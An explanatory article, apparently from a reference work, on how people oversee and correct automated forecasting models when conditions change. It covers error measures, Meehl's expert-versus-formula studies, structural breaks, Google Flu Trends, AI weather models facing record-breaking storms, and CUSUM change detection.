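# Human oversight of automated forecasting: correcting models when conditions change

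## What automated forecasts are and how people oversee them

An automated forecasting system is software that estimates a future quantity from past data. A sandwich shop might use one to predict next week's sales from earlier sales, and order its bread accordingly. Suppose the council is about to close the road outside for a week. The manager has seen the notice, but the software has only sales figures and a calendar, so its forecast doesn't account for the closure. Someone has to decide whether to change the forecast, and by how much.

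Human oversight of automated forecasting concerns decisions of this kind, which also arise when health agencies predict the course of an epidemic and when weather services predict the track of a hurricane. In this case, the person who has seen the notice should probably overrule the software. It is much less clear that people should do so as a general policy, because in seventy years of studies comparing experts with statistical formulas, the formulas have mostly done better.

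### From past data to a decision

The forecast starts with data that somebody chose. Zhu, in *Forecasting Systems in the Age of AI*, lists typical inputs for a retail model: sales in earlier weeks, moving averages, markers for holidays, flags for promotions and stockouts, and outside signals such as the weather or search interest. Software then fits a model to the data, which means that it finds the numbers that would have brought a formula closest to past sales. The shop's fitted formula might be:

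next week's sales = 120 + 0.4 × this week's sales + 40 if there is a promotion

The 120, the 0.4 and the 40 are estimated from the shop's history. If the shop sold 200 sandwiches this week and plans no promotion, the formula gives 120 + 0.4 × 200 = 200. This is the baseline forecast, which the system produces before anyone changes it. The last step is the decision based on the forecast, which here is to order enough bread for 200 sandwiches. If the manager lowers the forecast from 200 to 120 before ordering, that change is a correction.

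Most commercial systems use far larger models than this. A machine-learning model can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. In Zhu's example, a promotion works well after several weeks of stable inventory and poorly just after a holiday surge. The choice of inputs still limits what the model can learn. Zhu imagines two analysts who run the same algorithm on the same weekly sales. One supplies only the month and the promotion flags, while the other adds recent sales, rolling averages and holidays, so they have in effect built two different forecasting systems. Neither system can learn the effect of road closures, because neither has a column for them. Even if the shop added one, the model might have only one or two past closures to learn from.

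### Measuring the errors

Forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast value. Here are four weeks at the shop. The council closed the road in the fourth week.

| Week | Baseline forecast | Actual sales | Error | Size of error as % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 200 | −10 | 5% |
| 2 (promotion) | 240 | 250 | +10 | 4% |
| 3 | 220 | 200 | −20 | 10% |
| 4 (road closure) | 200 | 100 | −100 | 100% |

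When error is calculated as the actual value minus the forecast, a negative error means the forecast was too high. Many demand planners subtract the actual value from the forecast instead, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* does, so it helps to check which convention a company uses before reading its reports.

The errors in weeks 1 and 2 add up to zero, although both forecasts missed. To stop misses from cancelling, forecasters drop the signs before averaging. The result is the mean absolute error (MAE), which over all four weeks is (10 + 10 + 20 + 100) / 4 = 35 sandwiches. Over the first three weeks, it was about 13.

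An MAE is hard to judge without knowing the scale of what is being forecast. *Error measures* notes that an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product selling 2,000 units and poor for one selling 30. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, accounts for scale by dividing each miss by the actual value before averaging. For the shop, the MAPE is (5% + 4% + 10% + 100%) / 4, or about 30%.

MAPE is very common but flawed. In week 4 the forecast was 200 and sales were 100, which counts as a 100% error. Had the forecast been 100 and sales 200, the forecast would have missed by the same number of sandwiches, but the error would have been 50%. A planner whose bonus depends on MAPE therefore has a reason to forecast low. If the closure had cut sales to zero, the percentage would have been undefined. Some software leaves such periods out of the average, so neither a forecast of 100 nor one of 1,000 for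 a week with no sales affects the score. One fix is to divide the total of the misses by total sales, which gives 140 / 750, or about 19%, for the four weeks.

Any of these figures also needs a horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. The shop's horizon is one week. A longer horizon usually makes forecasting harder, and it leaves more time for the council to announce a road closure after the software has produced the forecast.

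If the manager does cut the week 4 forecast to 120, the error shrinks from −100 to −20 and the four-week MAE falls from 35 to 15. That is a good correction, but it is only one, and as *Error measures* points out, a single error is not enough to distinguish a bad method from bad luck. Picking out the dramatic weeks makes the problem worse. Scoring a model only on rare, extreme events can make a highly accurate one look poor, which training slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, call the "forecaster's dilemma". A fair test of the manager has to include the weeks when she expected trouble and none came.

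### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made that demand of clinicians in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical" prediction to mean an expert's informal judgment, and "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction to mean a rule that turns the rates of past outcomes into a forecast. He asked which predicts better from the same information. Recht stresses in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that Meehl confined this comparison to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and left open-ended questions to the clinician.

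The formulas in the early studies were crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 1,000 men who had come up for parole in Illinois, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of failure 30% and 51%. Accounts differ on how often Burgess's score was right. Recht gives 86% for success and 51% for failure, while Meehl's book gives 76% and 69%. On Meehl's figures the psychiatrists were a little better at predicting success, but they could leave out the men they were unsure about, whereas the score was used to classify everyone.

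Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's summaries of several other studies. In one, by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 university freshmen by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Experienced counsellors had those two numbers plus further tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. For the men, the clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the counsellors' extra information and time produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

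Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, that compared a formula's predictions with an expert's. In all but one, the formula roughly equalled or beat the expert. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that nobody knew how good the clinicians were. Some of the formulas also had an unfair advantage, because researchers had tested them on the same people whose data they had used to set the weights.

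Later reviews were much broader and found much the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Recht's count of its 136 comparisons, 46% favoured the formula, 48% were close to a tie, and fewer than 6% clearly favoured the clinician. In a second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, 52% of the 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were close to a tie, and 10% favoured the clinician.

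The formula is often only as accurate as the experts. Its advantage on average is real but modest, and these numbers hardly show that experts are useless. The practical case for the formula rests at least as much on cost, because a clerk with an equation is cheap and seldom less accurate than an expert.

Recht argues that the result is close to a mathematical certainty once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Take all the cases that look identical in the recorded data, and suppose that the event happens in a share *q* of them. A forecaster who sees only those data has no grounds for treating the cases differently, and so gives them all the same probability *p*. One standard penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Its average over the group is

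*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the event happens 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 earns an average penalty of 0.09. A bolder forecaster who says 1 every time gets 0.10, and a cautious one who says 0.7 gets 0.13. The past rate is the best available answer, and working out past rates is exactly what a statistical formula does.

The argument holds only if the person has no relevant information that the formula lacks and the old rate still applies. Recht doubts that the old rate still applies in practice, noting that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years. Meehl's most famous example concerns relevant information that the formula lacks.

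### The broken leg

Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. A friend who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg puts the chance near zero, and is right to ignore the table. Forecasters now call this kind of fact a broken-leg cue, meaning a rare, decisive fact about the case at hand that the model does not take into account. The road closure is another example.

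Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such things. But he treated a clinician's sense of having noticed one as another prediction, to be checked against its own record. He saw no reason to care "whether you think this one is different" until somebody had counted how often such feelings turn out to be correct.

Suppose a rule always predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, and over 100 Fridays it is right 90 times. A friend overrules it on 20 of those Fridays and is right on 8 of them. The friend has caught 8 of the 10 Fridays on which Glotz stayed at home, which is impressive, but has also turned 12 correct predictions into wrong ones, so overall accuracy drops to 86%. Overruling a yes-or-no rule improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are right, which is hard to achieve when the rule is wrong only one time in ten. An actual broken leg easily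 justifies overruling it, but a hunch that Glotz looked tired on Thursday probably does not, and tired Thursdays are much more common than broken legs. This is why people on Meehl's side of the dispute commonly warn that experts see too many broken legs.

Meehl's own cases include some direct evidence for the warning. In a study by Melton, fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 freshmen and predicted their grades. A two-variable equation had a significantly lower mean absolute error. When the counsellors knew the equation's prediction, they tended to do worse than if they had copied it, though this result was only borderline significant. Access to the equation did help the counsellors who predicted poorly catch up with those who predicted well.

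The expert's observations can still be useful. In another of Meehl's cases, skilled readers of social-work interviews rated various features of each client, and a very rough index built from those ratings predicted the client's later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance. They could identify the relevant features but could not combine them into a prediction. For the shop, this suggests that the manager should where possible enter the closure into the system as data, with an estimate of its effect, and overrule the total by feel only as a fallback. Since she has only one past closure on record, the fallback may be her only option.

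### In, on and out of the loop

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. How closely that person is involved varies widely, and three basic positions have conventional names.

A person in the loop approves each forecast before anyone acts on it, like the shop manager who looks at the 200 every Monday and either accepts or changes it. A person on the loop lets forecasts go through by default, watches how the system is doing, and steps in when something looks wrong. With people out of the loop, nobody reviews forecasts in operation, though people choose the data and the model and test the result beforehand. The labels vary somewhat. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*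 reports that the EU's ethics guidelines use "in" and "on", while Singapore's PDPC, in its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), calls the supervisor's position "over the loop".

The number of forecasts often determines whether a person can be in the loop, approving each one. A manager can do this in a shop with a dozen products. A chain that sells 3,000 products in 100 stores needs 300,000 forecasts a week, and approving them all at ten seconds each would take more than 800 hours. Meehl's evidence is also a reason not to have a person approve every forecast, since most will be for ordinary weeks, when someone who changes the forecast is more likely to have imagined an exception like his broken leg than to have found one.

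The road closure is harder to catch when the supervisor stands further back. According to EDPS, a common mistake about oversight is to assume that a system will flag odd cases and leave them to a human, when it may have no mechanism for handing a decision over, even if its own uncertainty is high. In the shop's case there is no uncertainty to detect. The formula gives 200 for the week of the closure, as it would for any other week following sales of 200, and a supervisor scanning a screen of forecasts would see nothing strange about it.

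EDPS warns that adding a person to the loop does not by itself improve the outcome, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside that person's control. The manager may carefully approve every forecast on Monday, but if the bread order goes out that night and the council puts up its notice on Tuesday, she will still have bread for 200.

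## Why a model keeps forecasting conditions that have passed

Suppose the council decides to keep the road shut for good, and the shop's sales settle at 100 sandwiches a week. The software receives the new sales figures every Monday, but after every week of 100 its formula still gives 120 + 0.4 × 100 = 160. The forecast will stay 60 too high until somebody re-estimates the 120 and the 0.4. Those numbers come from a period when sales hovered around 200, and they pull every forecast part of the way back to that level.

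Rigidity is a model's tendency to keep applying relationships estimated from past data after they have stopped holding. It has four main causes. The deciding fact may be missing from the data, like the notice about the road. The level or trend of the series may have changed abruptly, as the shop's sales just did. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome may have changed, so that a promotion that used to add 40 sandwiches now adds 10. Or the case may lie outside the range of the training data, as when a festival brings ten times the usual crowd. One event can involve several of these causes. The road closure, for example, is a missing fact in its first week and a change in level a month later. Separating the causes is still useful because waiting for more data fixes only some of them.

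### Facts that are not in the data

*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) divides the information a forecaster might use into two sets. One contains the "normal forces" that move the outcome from month to month, such as prices, incomes and interest rates. The other contains "break drivers", which shift the whole relation between those forces and the outcome and often come from outside economics, as with a new law, a war or a technical invention. Forecasting models mostly contain the normal forces.

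Whether anyone can predict a break depends on what information they have. In October 1769, a Maori looking out to sea could not have foreseen Captain Cook's arrival, but an observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have plotted the ship's course and predicted the day it would arrive. Like the observer on the shore, the shop's software lacks the information it would need. More sales history wouldn't help, because past sales contain no information about what the council will do.

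Numbers without context can also be ambiguous in a way that no amount of modelling resolves. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a reading that drops to zero and stays there. On an industrial battery it means a sensor has come loose, and in retail sales it means the shop has closed for the night. They conclude that trying to build one forecasting model for all kinds of series is a mistake, which is a much stronger claim than the example supports. Their narrower point, that a model working only from history can't foresee an outside intervention, is hard to dispute.

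Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much forecasts improve when a model's inputs include the timing of a policy change. They took windows around known changes in government policy from Thai records of infectious diseases from 1980 to 2021. At each point in a window, a pretrained model (one trained beforehand on other data and used without further fitting) forecast the next three observations, either with or without the time remaining until the policy change as an input. Including it cut the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, when the three steps ahead ran across it. The advantage faded afterwards as observations from the new period came in. Every run already included a marker for whether the policy would probably push cases up or down, so the 25% reduction came from the timing alone.

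### Changes of level, and how fast to follow them

Economists call a lasting jump in the average of a series a location shift. Castle and colleagues consider location shifts left out of a model the worst source of systematic forecast failure. They point to the financial crisis of 2007–2010, when mortgage lending and house prices fell fast and few forecasters had anticipated the timing or size. These shifts are so damaging because the errors all go the same way. Ordinary errors in bread orders cancel out over a few months, but a sandwich forecast that is 60 too high every week leaves 60 unsold sandwiches every week.

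When a trend ends, a model that keeps extending it makes larger errors the further ahead it forecasts. If sales have grown by 5 a week for a year and then stop growing, a model that starts from the latest figure and keeps adding 5 will be 5 too high for next week and 50 too high for ten weeks ahead.

Many systems try to keep up by adjusting the forecast after each observation. The simplest method is exponential smoothing:

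new forecast = *a* × latest value + (1 − *a*) × old forecast

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the latest value gets. Suppose demand for a product has been steady at 100, the forecast is also 100, and demand then drops to 60 and stays there. With *a* = 0.2, the first new forecast is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92. Each further observation closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after *n* observations at the new level the forecast is 60 + 40 × (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

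| Observations since the drop | Forecast with *a* = 0.2 | Forecast with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 | 80 |
| 2 | 86 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 65 |
| 5 | 73 | 61 |
| 10 | 64 | 60 |

Dai and colleagues want researchers to score forecasting models on their "time to recovery" after an outside intervention. If recovery means getting within 5 units of the new level, the slower setting takes ten observations, or ten months for a product with monthly data, and the faster one takes three.

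The obvious response is to choose a large *a*, but speed has a price. Suppose that nothing has changed and demand merely varies at random around 100. A smoothed forecast is a weighted average of all past values, with weight *a* on the latest, *a*(1 − *a*) on the one before, *a*(1 − *a*)² on the one before that, and so on. If the random variations are independent, the variance of the forecast is the noise variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is

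*a*² × [1 + (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)⁴ + …] = *a* / (2 − *a*)

The share of noise variance that passes into the forecast is 0.11 for *a* = 0.2 and three times as much, 0.33, for the fast setting of *a* = 0.5. Because underlying demand hasn't changed, all of this variation is error.

Suppose weekly demand has a standard deviation of 10, so the noise variance is 100. Next week's unavoidable noise adds 100 to the mean squared error under either setting. Random variation in the forecast adds 11 under the slow setting and 33 under the fast one, so the fast setting's error is about 22 higher in every quiet week. When demand drops from 100 to 60, the squared gaps between the forecast and the new level add up to about 4,440 under the slow setting and 2,130 under the fast one. The difference of about 2,310 offsets the fast setting's extra error over roughly 104 quiet weeks. If drops of this size come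 less than once every two years, the slow setting is better overall. For drops of 20 instead of 40, the difference offsets only 26 quiet weeks.

The right amount of rigidity depends on how often the world changes and by how much, and forecasters seldom know either well. A model needs some rigidity to ignore noise. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 10, a week at 60 would be very unusual, and a person would be right to suspect a change. But if the noise follows a normal curve, demand falls to 85 or lower by chance about one week in fifteen. Neither the software nor the manager can determine from one such week whether anything has changed. This is also the basic difficulty in designing an automatic alarm.

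Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) explain in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that the same trade-off applies to any model fitted to a stretch of history. A long stretch averages out more of the noise, but if it reaches back past a break, it also pulls the forecast towards the old conditions. If a shop's weekly figure is 200 for 100 weeks and then 100 for ten weeks, the average of all 110 weeks gives a forecast of 191. The average of the last ten weeks gives 100, but when conditions are stable, a ten-week average varies much more than a 110-week one. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price tested several ways of giving old data less weight, using simulated series and a large number of British and American economic series, and found that no method was best throughout.

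Sophisticated models face the same trade-off. In a separate experiment, Dudley and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on artificial sequences of 30 points. The rule linking input to output switched once, between the 10th point and the 20th. Networks that weren't given the date of the switch made larger errors than informed ones even before it happened, because their predictions already allowed for a possible change. At the switch, their squared error rose to nearly ten times that of the networks given the date in advance, and they needed several more observations to recover. Networks that received the date one step late recovered immediately. The uninformed networks' errors closely matched those of the best possible statistical strategy without the date, so they recovered slowly because evidence of the switch took time to accumulate, not because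 they had learned badly.

### Models with nothing fitted to go stale

Pretrained forecasting models complicate this account. Models such as Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM learned from large collections of unrelated series, and they can forecast from the shop's recent sales without being fitted to the shop's own history. *CLOUDADV* (2026), which deals with choosing the size of rented cloud computers, treats this as an advantage when conditions drift, because the model has no fitted parameters to become stale. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), which compared methods on series taken from organisations' event logs, provides some evidence for this. When one series drifted, Chronos-2 and another pretrained model, MOIRAI-2.0, missed the drift at first and then adapted. XGBoost, a popular method that builds forecasts from many small decision trees, did not adapt.

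Part of the explanation is a simple piece of rescaling. Before forecasting, Chronos-2 subtracts the average of the recent data and divides by their standard deviation, and it reverses both steps at the end. A run of sales around 200 and a run of the same shape around 100 therefore become identical inputs. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, write this property as

*f*(*ax* + *b*) = *a f*(*x*) + *b*

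where *f* is the forecasting model, *x* is the recent data, *a* is any positive number (here a change of scale, unrelated to smoothing) and *b* is any change of level. If the recent data and the outcome both move down by 100, the forecast moves down by 100 too and the error stays the same. This protects a series that has fully settled at its new level. In the first weeks after a break, the recent data still consist mostly of old values, and the rescaling can't help much.

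Rescaling also does nothing about a change of pattern. Bishi and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM on nine shifts in three sets of road-traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends or from peak hours to quiet ones. In seven of the nine, the models did at least as well after the shift as before it. But on weekends in one dataset their error rose by up to 29%, although the usual statistical measures rated this the mildest of that dataset's three shifts. Those measures mostly detect changes in level and scale, which the models remove by rescaling, but rescaling doesn't remove a change in the daily rhythm. A rule that chose its forecasting method by the timestamp did better than both pretrained models on those weekends, with a mean absolute error of 21.6 vehicles per quarter of an hour, against 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2.

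The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do. Halving everyone's traffic might not make such a model any less accurate, while moving the rush hour by two hours could ruin its forecasts.

### Relations that no longer hold

A model can fail even when its inputs are complete, accurate and current, because the relation between those inputs and the outcome has changed. Castle and colleagues cite a British example. Economists had used prices, incomes and the return people gave up by holding money to model how much of it they held. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. Holding money became more attractive at the same prices and incomes, so the old model gave wrong answers until modellers added the new interest rate.

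The best-known failure of this kind is Google Flu Trends, which ran in the late 2000s and early 2010s. It used Google searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the real figures about two weeks late, and the service was meant to fill the gap. Its developers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by accident. The developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which is related to flu only in that both come in winter. The first version partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

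Google's engineers revised the model that year, and it later began to overestimate instead of underestimate. Its estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013. It was more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than news coverage. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Alarming news coverage, a popular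 explanation, may have contributed in the last winter by sending healthy people to the search engine, but it can't account for two years of overestimates. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because Google never published the 45 terms in the model.

The errors followed a pattern that the system could have used to reduce them. After an overestimate one week, another was likely the next, and the size of the error varied with the season. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had a mean absolute error 36% lower than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources and adjusting for recent errors made it 52% lower. The searches still contained useful information about flu, but the fixed formula for estimating patient numbers from them was out of date.

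### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The remaining cause of rigidity can arise even if the world doesn't change. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. A gray swan storm follows the same physical laws as any other storm, so a model that had learned those laws from weaker storms could in principle forecast it.

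In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can predict storms stronger than any it trained on. They created these "gray swans" artificially by removing strong storms from the training data. Their model was FourCastNet, which learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and their data were global weather records from 1979 to 2015. From one copy of the records they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and this threshold roughly removes storms of Category 3 and above. Because it also removes a quarter of the data, they made a control copy that was missing a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong storms. Another copy omitted strong cyclones only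 in the western Pacific, and a fourth omitted them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four copies and five on the full records, then tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The models trained on the full records forecast these storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength somewhat. The control models did about equally well, so the smaller amount of data was not a problem. The models trained without strong cyclones failed: their storms intensified at first, but the intensification slowed sharply near a central pressure of 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any in the training set, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day,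 the forecasts showed a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that anything was wrong.

This resembles the sandwich formula and its pull towards 200, although the model is much more complicated. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths. An average score can mislead when extreme events contribute almost nothing to it, though scoring a model only on extreme events can also mislead, as the "forecaster's dilemma" shows.

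Models trained without strong storms from one ocean basin could still forecast intensification there, often to well below 970 hPa, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other basins. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, models trained without that basin's strong cyclones matched those trained on the full records. All the training sets also included mid-latitude systems with similarly low pressure, but these didn't help with tropical cyclones, which draw their energy from a different physical process.

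Sun and colleagues tested only one type of extreme and one model, FourCastNet, which was no longer new by 2025. They expected other AI weather models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way. A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on a real event. In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres, and their forecasts were still useful at eight days. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

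The training data for GraphCast and AIFS contained comparable or heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, so the models may not have gone beyond that data after all. The follow-up found signs that they had transferred what they learned from those places, and no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker storms. This part of the evidence is indirect, because retraining these larger models from scratch without the similar storms would have been extremely expensive. If this finding is right, an event without local precedent is much less of a worry than one without precedent anywhere.

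AI models can still forecast some aspects of cyclones well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with the physics-based ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts) run by the European weather centre ECMWF. The best AI model, FGN, forecast location better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, but it underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database has since beaten specialised regional models on intensity. A shortage of strong cyclones in the training data may therefore explain much of this weakness.

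### Forecasts that change what they predict

In all the cases so far, the forecast had no effect on the outcome, but forecasts often change the outcome when people act on them. Castle and colleagues give the example of a driver who has the car's brakes repaired and soon afterwards avoids a crash by making an emergency stop. The decision to repair the brakes rested on an implicit forecast of an accident. The accident didn't happen, but the driver has no reason to complain about the repair. Likewise, if a health agency predicts a surge of infections and people stay at home as a result, the surge may be small, and the forecast will look like a false alarm in the records.

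Acting on a bad forecast can also make it look good. If the shop manager predicts sales of 120 sandwiches and orders bread for 120, she can't sell more than that. Perhaps 150 people wanted a sandwich, but the till records 120 sales and the forecast looks perfect. When the software next re-estimates its formula, it will use that 120 as though it measured demand. This is one reason retail models need the stockout flags on Zhu's list of inputs.

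More data of the same kind doesn't solve either problem, because the records don't contain what would have happened otherwise. This gap also makes human corrections harder to score, since a manager who changes the forecast usually changes the order as well.

### What it takes to forecast a break

If breaks cause so much trouble, the natural remedy is to forecast the break itself. Castle and colleagues list six conditions for doing so, all of which have to hold:

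1. The break is predictable, which in practice means that something causes it beforehand.
2. Information about that cause exists.
3. The forecaster has the information at the time of making the forecast.
4. The forecasting model incorporates it.
5. There is a workable method for selecting the right model.
6. The resulting forecast is accurate enough to be useful, and comes with an accurate measure of its own uncertainty.

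They illustrate the list with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which was caused by an undersea earthquake off Sumatra. Nobody at the time had the information to predict the earthquake, although later research showed that the stress in that region was measurable. Once the earthquake had happened, the wave's arrival on distant coasts was easier to forecast, because physics provides a good model of how a tsunami travels. Instruments that could have given warning were already operating in the Pacific but not in the Indian Ocean, so the necessary information never reached anyone who could use it.

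Economic breaks are harder to forecast because several of the conditions for doing so tend to fail at once. Before the financial crisis, risky mortgages and high levels of debt were visible, but huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets became known only later. Some of the damage came from decisions that could have gone the other way. The investment bank Bear Stearns had merged with JPMorgan, while Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Economists also disagree about which model to use, even when they have the data. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry admit that they have no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break.

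Another variable can explain a sudden jump in sales only if it has jumped too. To use that variable as a warning, the forecaster must either predict its jump or observe it early enough to act. Economists have looked for such leading indicators for decades with unimpressive results.

Thresholds are a partial exception. If a bank's assets exceed its debts by 5% of the assets' value, a fall of slightly more than 5% in that value makes it bankrupt, and such a fall need not be much larger than usual. A model that includes the threshold could therefore, in principle, predict the break from ordinary data. Models of this type have a mixed record so far.

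The list has two fallbacks for breaks that nobody foresees. One is to forecast the course of the break while it is under way. The other is to have a robust method ready that at least stops the same error from repeating. The crudest robust method is to forecast that next week's sales will equal this week's. When the road closes for good, this method is wrong by 100 in the first week and then correctly predicts 100, while the shop's fitted formula keeps predicting 160. But copying the latest value is smoothing with *a* = 1, which, as shown earlier, passes the full variance of the noise into every forecast.

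The road closure comes close to meeting the conditions. It has a cause, the council has announced it, and the manager has read the notice. It falls short because the model has no input for this information. The manager can correct the forecast by hand, but its accuracy then depends on how well she guesses the size of the drop.

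## Detecting a change and letting the system adjust itself

If nobody knows about a change beforehand, the first sign of it is usually a bad forecast. One bad forecast may be noise, but a run of misses in the same direction is much better evidence of a change. An accuracy report can easily hide such a run. Zhu's *Governing Forecasts Over Time* describes a retailer whose mean absolute error (MAE) stays moderate while sales keep coming in above the forecast. The report looks acceptable, yet the shops are short of staff and stock every week. The MAE doesn't reflect the sign or order of the errors, which would have revealed the problem.

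### Adding up the errors

The standard tool for spotting such a run is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It works as follows:

1. Take the errors from a period when the forecasts worked well, and compute their average and standard deviation.
2. When a new error comes in, subtract that average and divide by that standard deviation. The result is the standardised error.
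3. Update a running total *S*, which starts at zero: *S* = max(0, previous *S* + standardised error − *k*).
4. Raise an alarm if *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a plain total of the errors would wander further from zero over time by chance. Subtracting *k* each time pulls the total back down. Keeping the total from falling below zero prevents a long quiet spell from building up a negative balance, which would delay a later alarm. The best *k* is half the shift that the forecaster most wants to catch, measured in standard deviations, so the common choice of 0.5 is designed to catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

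Suppose the sandwich shop's errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 20. In week 5 an office opens nearby and lifts average sales from 200 to 240. The formula partly follows, because 120 + 0.4 × 240 = 216, so after the first week its forecasts are about 24 too low. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the total might develop like this:

| Week | Error | Standardised error | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
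| 1 | +10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −20 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +24 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 (office opens) | +36 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | +14 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | +38 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | +8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 | +34 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | +32 | 1.6 | 5.1 (alarm) |

None of these errors reaches two standard deviations, so none is remarkable by itself. The total also gives a rough date for the change, which Bourazas places just after *S* was last zero. Here that is week 5, the correct week.

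This version catches only forecasts that are too low. A two-sided rule also catches forecasts that are too high by keeping a second total with the signs of the errors reversed, and it raises an alarm when either total passes *h*.

### The burden of false alarms

Chance alone will eventually push one of the totals over the limit. A standard table from the software company SAS gives the average number of checks before a two-sided rule raises an alarm. JMP, a statistics program, gives the same figures for a simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single error exceeds three standard deviations.

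| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Checks until alarm, single-error limit | Checks until alarm, CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

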